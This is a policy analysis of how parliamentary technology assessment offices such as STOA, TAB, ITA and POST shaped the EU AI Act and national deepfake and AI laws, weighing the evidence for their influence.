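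In June 2023, 13 months after the study, Parliament voted to ban the practice in publicly accessible spaces for everyone, including private users. The data protection authorities had called for the same ban two years earlier, and campaign groups had been collecting signatures against biometric mass surveillance since February 2021. Negotiators dropped the ban for private users in the trilogues, so even if the study persuaded MEPs, it did not change the law on this point.

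The draft Act classed police software for detecting deepfakes as high-risk but required only disclosure for deepfakes themselves. Georgieva and colleagues found this mismatch hard to justify. The Council removed it in its 2022 position by taking the detection tools off the high-risk list, and the final Act does the same. This eased the rules for police and left deepfakes in the lower category, although Georgieva and colleagues were mainly concerned that the draft underestimated the risks of private AI. They cited a 2021 article by the legal scholar Tobias Mahler when criticizing the mismatch, so governments could have found that criticism elsewhere.

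### Redress and later assessment

Georgieva and colleagues doubted that transparency alone would help people harmed by AI. They would first have to realise that they had been harmed, then work out which part of a service was AI, and then show that they could not have foreseen the harm when they consented. The European Parliamentary Research Service's accompanying brief for MEPs, *Regulatory divergences in the draft AI act* (2022), repeats this argument. The proposed remedies were to state in the Act how people's existing data protection rights applied to AI, and to combine disclosure with a right to withdraw.

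The final Act allows anyone to complain to the supervising authority, and people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems can ask for an explanation. It contains no general right to withdraw from an AI system's use, which was the most distinctive part of the option. The rights to complain and to an explanation are weaker evidence of the study's influence, because the data protection authorities had already criticised the draft in 2021 for overlooking the people AI systems affect.

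Georgieva and colleagues also called for assessing AI's long-term effects on society once systems were in use. The Commission's proposal already included regular evaluations of the law and a yearly review of the high-risk list, and the final Act extends the yearly review to the bans. These evaluations are mainly meant to determine whether the rules need changing. The Act's new fundamental rights impact assessment requires deployers to examine how a system affects people, but they must do this before first use, whereas Georgieva and colleagues wanted to measure effects that build up over time.

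That assessment is closer to another of their suggestions, to clarify how checks under the AI Act relate to those under data protection law. Deployers can build on an assessment they have already done for data protection. EDRi reports that the Digital Omnibus kept the new assessment despite pressure to weaken it, but warns that deployers could use the links between the two as a shortcut and examine only the risks to personal data.

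## National parliaments' use of AI reports, member surveys and evaluations

STOA's studies could directly reach the MEPs who amended the AI Act. The other EPTA offices advise parliaments that had no vote on it, so any influence these offices had is more likely to appear in national laws and government policies.

### EPTA's joint reports on AI

EPTA published *Generative Artificial Intelligence. Opportunities, Risks and Policy Challenges* in October 2023, in time for its annual conference in Barcelona. The report has 15 chapters by individual EPTA members, including STOA, and a joint summary on democracy, health, education and work. The offices also asked members of their parliaments six questions. Most respondents described generative AI as a tool with both benefits and risks, but on democracy they mainly mentioned dangers such as disinformation. The summary discusses their answers but does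 not give the number of respondents, so it is hard to know how widely parliamentarians shared these views.

The date left little chance to influence the AI Act, because Parliament had already adopted its position and the political agreement was only two months away. The negotiators had not yet settled the rules for general-purpose AI, which STOA's chapter covered. But the joint summary contains only a question about what kind of rules AI needs and a call for thoughtful regulation, so it gave the negotiators no wording to adopt.

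The report reached some legislators. TAB notes in its account of 2023 that members of the Bundestag's research committee attended the Barcelona conference in large numbers. Their attendance is evidence of interest in the subject, but not evidence that anyone used the report afterwards.

EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) came out a year later, two months after the Act entered into force. Nineteen members contributed, and the Norwegian Board of Technology, which held the presidency, edited the summary for a conference with representatives of 27 parliaments. The report is more practical than the 2023 one, and much of its summary consists of short examples that other countries could copy. In France, for instance, a language model summarises proposed amendments and assigns them to the right committee and ministry, which takes 15 minutes instead of six to ten hours. In Denmark,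 seven parties have promised not to make deepfakes of politicians without their consent.

By then the report could affect the AI Act only through later amendments or the way countries applied the Act. It could also influence national laws, but the summary mostly describes what legislators had already done. It lists a French law of May 2024 on AI in political messaging and a Spanish bill to criminalise deepfakes, presenting both as examples rather than as results of EPTA members' advice. A parliament elsewhere could have taken an idea from the list, but its members would then probably cite the French law or the Spanish bill, leaving no record of the report's influence.

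EPTA's 2025 joint report covered energy, but individual offices have continued to work on AI. TAB (2026) lists new studies on AI in local electricity grids and on the risk that AI could help spread biological weapons.

### ChatGPT in the Bundestag

In early February 2023, the Bundestag's research committee gave TAB two months to prepare an overview of ChatGPT and similar language models, covering their technical, social and ethical effects, above all in education. *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023) covered the basics of the technology and its possible uses and effects. The committee discussed the paper with outside experts in a public session on 26 April, five days after the paper's date. TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) describes the paper as the basis for that debate.

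TAB's account of the year reports great interest from politicians and the media but names no bill, amendment or government measure that followed this hearing. That is not necessarily a failure, because the committee had asked for an overview, not advice on a particular bill.

The study was also not well placed to influence the AI Act. The Council had adopted its position in December 2022, so the German government would have had to bring TAB's findings into the trilogues. The Commission's proposal already treated AI in education, the study's main focus, as a high-risk area.

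The clearest consequence of the quick study was that it encouraged TAB to introduce TA-Kompakt, a series of short reports on urgent topics. TAB is also working on a longer study of AI in education, which it expects to finish in 2026.

Two other TAB reports got further in 2023, when the full Bundestag debated them. One was about the influence of algorithms on public opinion and the other about data mining, the automated search for patterns in large amounts of data. TAB quotes speakers from six parties, several of whom praised its work. The Christian Democrat Stephan Albani referred to the report on data mining and concluded that Germany should use the technology in health care while respecting concerns about data protection. His speech is documented use of the report, but hardly anyone in the chamber would have disagreed with his conclusion, with or without the report.

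### Germany's deepfake report

TAB's short brief *Deepfakes* (Bovenschulte, 2019) described the technology two years before STOA's study of it came out. The Bundestag's digital committee later wanted a fuller report with an emphasis on the law, and the research committee commissioned one from TAB.

The deepfake report took a long time to complete. According to its official version, the Bundestag's *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (2026), two legal scholars delivered an expert opinion in June 2023, but staff changes at TAB then held up the project until 2024. TAB obtained a second opinion at the end of that year and updated the text in August 2025. The report was presented in the Bundestag in December 2025, according to KIT (2026), the Karlsruhe university whose institute runs TAB. The EU had meanwhile negotiated and adopted the AI Act.

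The report appeared shortly before the Council backed the ban on nudification apps and could have informed Germany's position, though the Grok scandal is the more likely trigger.

In *Deepfakes*, Madeira and Albrecht (2025) paid particular attention to existing and possible future law. They found that Germany had no explicit rules on deepfakes and that general laws left gaps, especially for sexualised deepfakes of adults. Enforcement was also poor, partly because many deepfakes come from abroad, and victims reported that the authorities were often reluctant to prosecute. TAB's *Deepfakes* (2026) summarises the options as better detection, targeted changes to the law, media education, and voluntary commitments by politicians and media organisations.

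By May 2026 the justice ministry had drafted a bill that would make it a crime merely to produce a sexualised deepfake. The bill would fill one of the gaps that Madeira and Albrecht identified, but the idea of changing the criminal law was older than their report, which mentions a 2024 proposal in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. In a foreword to the report, the research committee notes that deepfakes had already targeted some members of the Bundestag.

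The German government (Bundesregierung) explains the bill in *Deepfakes, digitale Persönlichkeitsrechtsverletzungen und Wirksamkeit bestehender rechtlicher Instrumente* (2026), its answer to written questions from members of the opposition party AfD. It describes the bill as a response to repeated demands from victims, practitioners and academics. TAB could be one of those academic sources, but the government does not mention it specifically.

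The same document does clearly show the government using TAB's report. When the AfD members asked about unreported cases, the government cited the report for studies that put the share of pornographic deepfakes at 96% or 98%. It also passed on TAB's warning that no one knows how reliable these figures are. In the TAMI typology, this is an effect on knowledge. On gaps in the law, however, the government referred the members to the ministry's draft rather than to TAB, and there is no sign that TAB's report shaped the remedy.

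The introduction to the AfD members' questions cites a newspaper and a legal news site, but not the study their own parliament had published earlier that year.

TAB may have a better chance of influencing how Germany applies the AI Act. In May 2026 the Bundestag was considering a bill that would decide which authorities supervise AI systems and enforce the Act's bans and labelling duties. Members of the Bundestag vote on this bill, whereas they had no vote on the Act itself.

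### Austria's action plan on deepfakes

The Austrian case shows more of the steps from advice to government policy. In November 2018, the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA), an EPTA member at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, and a partner institute prepared the Austrian Parliament's five-page briefing *Deepfakes*. According to the Austrian chapter of EPTA's 2024 report, Parliament later asked the government for a plan. A working group from several ministries, led by the interior ministry, delivered an "Action Plan Deepfakes" in 2022.

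The chapter is limited evidence that the briefing led to Parliament's request. Two ITA researchers wrote it, and it says only that the request came "following" the briefing, which could mean because of it or after it. ITA also updated the briefing in November 2022, so anyone who compares that version with the plan could mistake later additions for the original advice. A parliamentary motion that asked for the plan and cited the briefing would be much better evidence.

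The plan did not settle the matter in law, and in June 2026, more than seven years after the briefing, the Green MP Meri Disoski tabled a motion calling for immediate protection against deepfakes. The Austrian Parliament's record of the debate (2026) includes a complaint that a committee had rejected earlier Green proposals on criminal liability, help for victims, prevention and platform responsibility.

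ITA's work on generative AI had a more immediate effect, though on Parliament's research agenda and not on legislation. In May 2023 ITA wrote a briefing for the Austrian Parliament, *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), with the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, and advised Parliament to look into the technology's effects on politics. Following this advice, Parliament commissioned a full study from ITA itself in spring 2024, and an advisory group of MPs discussed the interim report that July.

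The connection is weaker in other countries. In Switzerland, TA-SWISS published a study of deepfakes in 2024. EPTA's summary, also from 2024, mentions a Swiss recommendation that public institutions and other organisations prepare contingency plans for harmful deepfakes. It also reports that several Swiss parties agreed to declare their use of AI in campaigns, but two large parties did not. The Dutch government requires impact assessments before public bodies use generative AI, which the Rathenau Instituut has also worked on. The summary does not credit either office with the Swiss agreement or the Dutch rule, and the shared subjects alone do not show that the offices influenced them.

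### Surveys and activity counts

Most figures on how legislators use technology assessment come from the assessment offices themselves. In 2009, the British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) surveyed parliamentarians about its short briefings, called POSTnotes. The table combines POST's figures and ITA's criteria, both from EPTA's comparative table, with figures from TAB.

| Indicator | Result | What it measures |
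|---|---|---|
| POST's survey, 2009 | Over 80% of 50 parliamentarians had used POSTnotes more than once in the past year | Use, as members remembered it |
| POST's mailing list | About 220 MPs and 170 members of the House of Lords had signed up | Interest |
| Requests to TAB | 40 to 50 per round, for about 12 projects | Demand |
| TAB in the Bundestag, 2023 | 12 mentions in official papers, 6 committee presentations, 2 plenary debates | Documented use |
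| Downloads of TAB's ChatGPT study, 2023 | 8,862, the most of any TAB publication | Readership, mostly of unknown identity |
| ITA's evaluation criteria | Publications, conference talks and research funding | Academic success |

POST surveyed 50 people, more than the 15 panel members STOA surveyed in 2014 but still few for two houses with well over 1,000 members. Even if POST had chosen the 50 at random, the true share of regular users could have been from about 67% to 89%. Members who liked POSTnotes may also have been more willing to take part. "Used" could mean anything from glancing at a note before a debate to preparing an amendment with it. In one documented case, a note on rare earth metals informed a House of Commons committee's inquiry into critical minerals.

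The number of requests TAB receives is a poor guide to its influence, because a committee can request a study when it wants to legislate, when it wants to postpone a decision, or when the subject is in the news. TAB treats the large number as a sign that members value its work, which is reasonable, since committees would be unlikely to keep requesting useless reports. But suggestions fell by about a third, from close to 70 for 12 places in an earlier round to 40 to 50 in recent years, and nothing else in the record points to a similar decline in influence.

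Mentions in official papers are better evidence because they show that someone used a report for a purpose, but twelve in a year is few. The Bundestag's sequential numbering shows that it issued almost 2,000 papers between 30 January and 13 May 2026. Most had nothing to do with technology, so the comparison is unfair to TAB, but legislators clearly do most of their work without citing it.

Outside assessments of these offices do not measure how parliaments use their reports. The Bundestag last put the contract to run TAB out to tender in 2023 and chose the Karlsruhe institute again, so the research committee was evidently satisfied enough not to change operators. Evaluation teams regularly review ITA, but mainly on the academic criteria in the table. ITA says it tries to follow up on the political results of its studies, though not always as systematically as it could.

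In each round, members request around 30 more topics than TAB has the capacity to study. Researchers could test the reports' influence more directly by comparing what the Bundestag later did about these topics with what it did about the 12 that TAB studied. The two groups would not be perfectly comparable, because the parties choose topics by consensus and may avoid the most divisive ones. Interviews with the people who drafted the bills could help separate the effect of a report from that of the choice of topic.

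### Examples of direct effects

Although Grunwald considers most of TAB's impact indirect, he gives three examples of a more direct effect, none of which concerns AI.

The most convincing example is a study of nanotechnology. In 2003 the Bundestag called on the government to promote research into the health risks of nanomaterials. The initiative came from the research committee, which is TAB's client, so the committee that received the advice also acted on it. Another study warned that a long power cut would cause numerous deaths within days. Grunwald credits it with prompting a critical review of civil protection and measures to protect the public and infrastructure. He names no new statute in either case.

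The third example, the clock-change study, may have contributed to the European Parliament's 2019 vote, but it did not lead to a change in the law. The member states did not reach the agreement that Parliament's decision required, and people in the EU continued to change their clocks.

The Rathenau Instituut reports a case that came closer to legislation. Its project on the trade in human body materials, which included the documentary *Baby for Sale*, led to a parliamentary round table and an official position from the Dutch cabinet. According to the institute's entry in EPTA's comparative table, government bodies then worked on the legal issues the study raised, with the institute's researchers as expert advisers. This involvement makes influence more plausible than a citation would, because the researchers could explain their findings to the officials working on the law. But this account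 comes from the institute itself and ends before any law was passed.

### Influence or better-informed debate

Critics can fairly object that none of the usual indicators measures influence, since a legislator can request and praise a report and still vote as planned. TAB and STOA partly agree, presenting satisfaction and demand only as indirect signs of their impact.

Grunwald responds that TAB should not try to steer legislation. He borrows a comparison in which researchers draw the maps and politicians choose the route. On this view, a report can succeed even if the Bundestag rejects every option, as long as members understood the options. An office that pushed for particular laws would also risk losing the trust of the parties that opposed those laws.

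This is a good argument against judging TAB by the number of laws it has changed, but it is not evidence that TAB has changed any. It can also make failure hard to detect, since almost any debate might have been worse without the report. Some offices claim to do more than improve debate. The Rathenau Instituut writes of "obvious political and societal impact", and the Norwegian Board of Technology of "ample evidence" that policymakers use its reports.

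To check whether debate is better informed, researchers could look at whether members repeat a report's findings accurately, mention its caveats, or drop a claim that it has refuted. Praise for TAB in a plenary speech would not pass such a test, but the German government's answer on deepfakes would, because it quoted a striking statistic together with TAB's warning about it.
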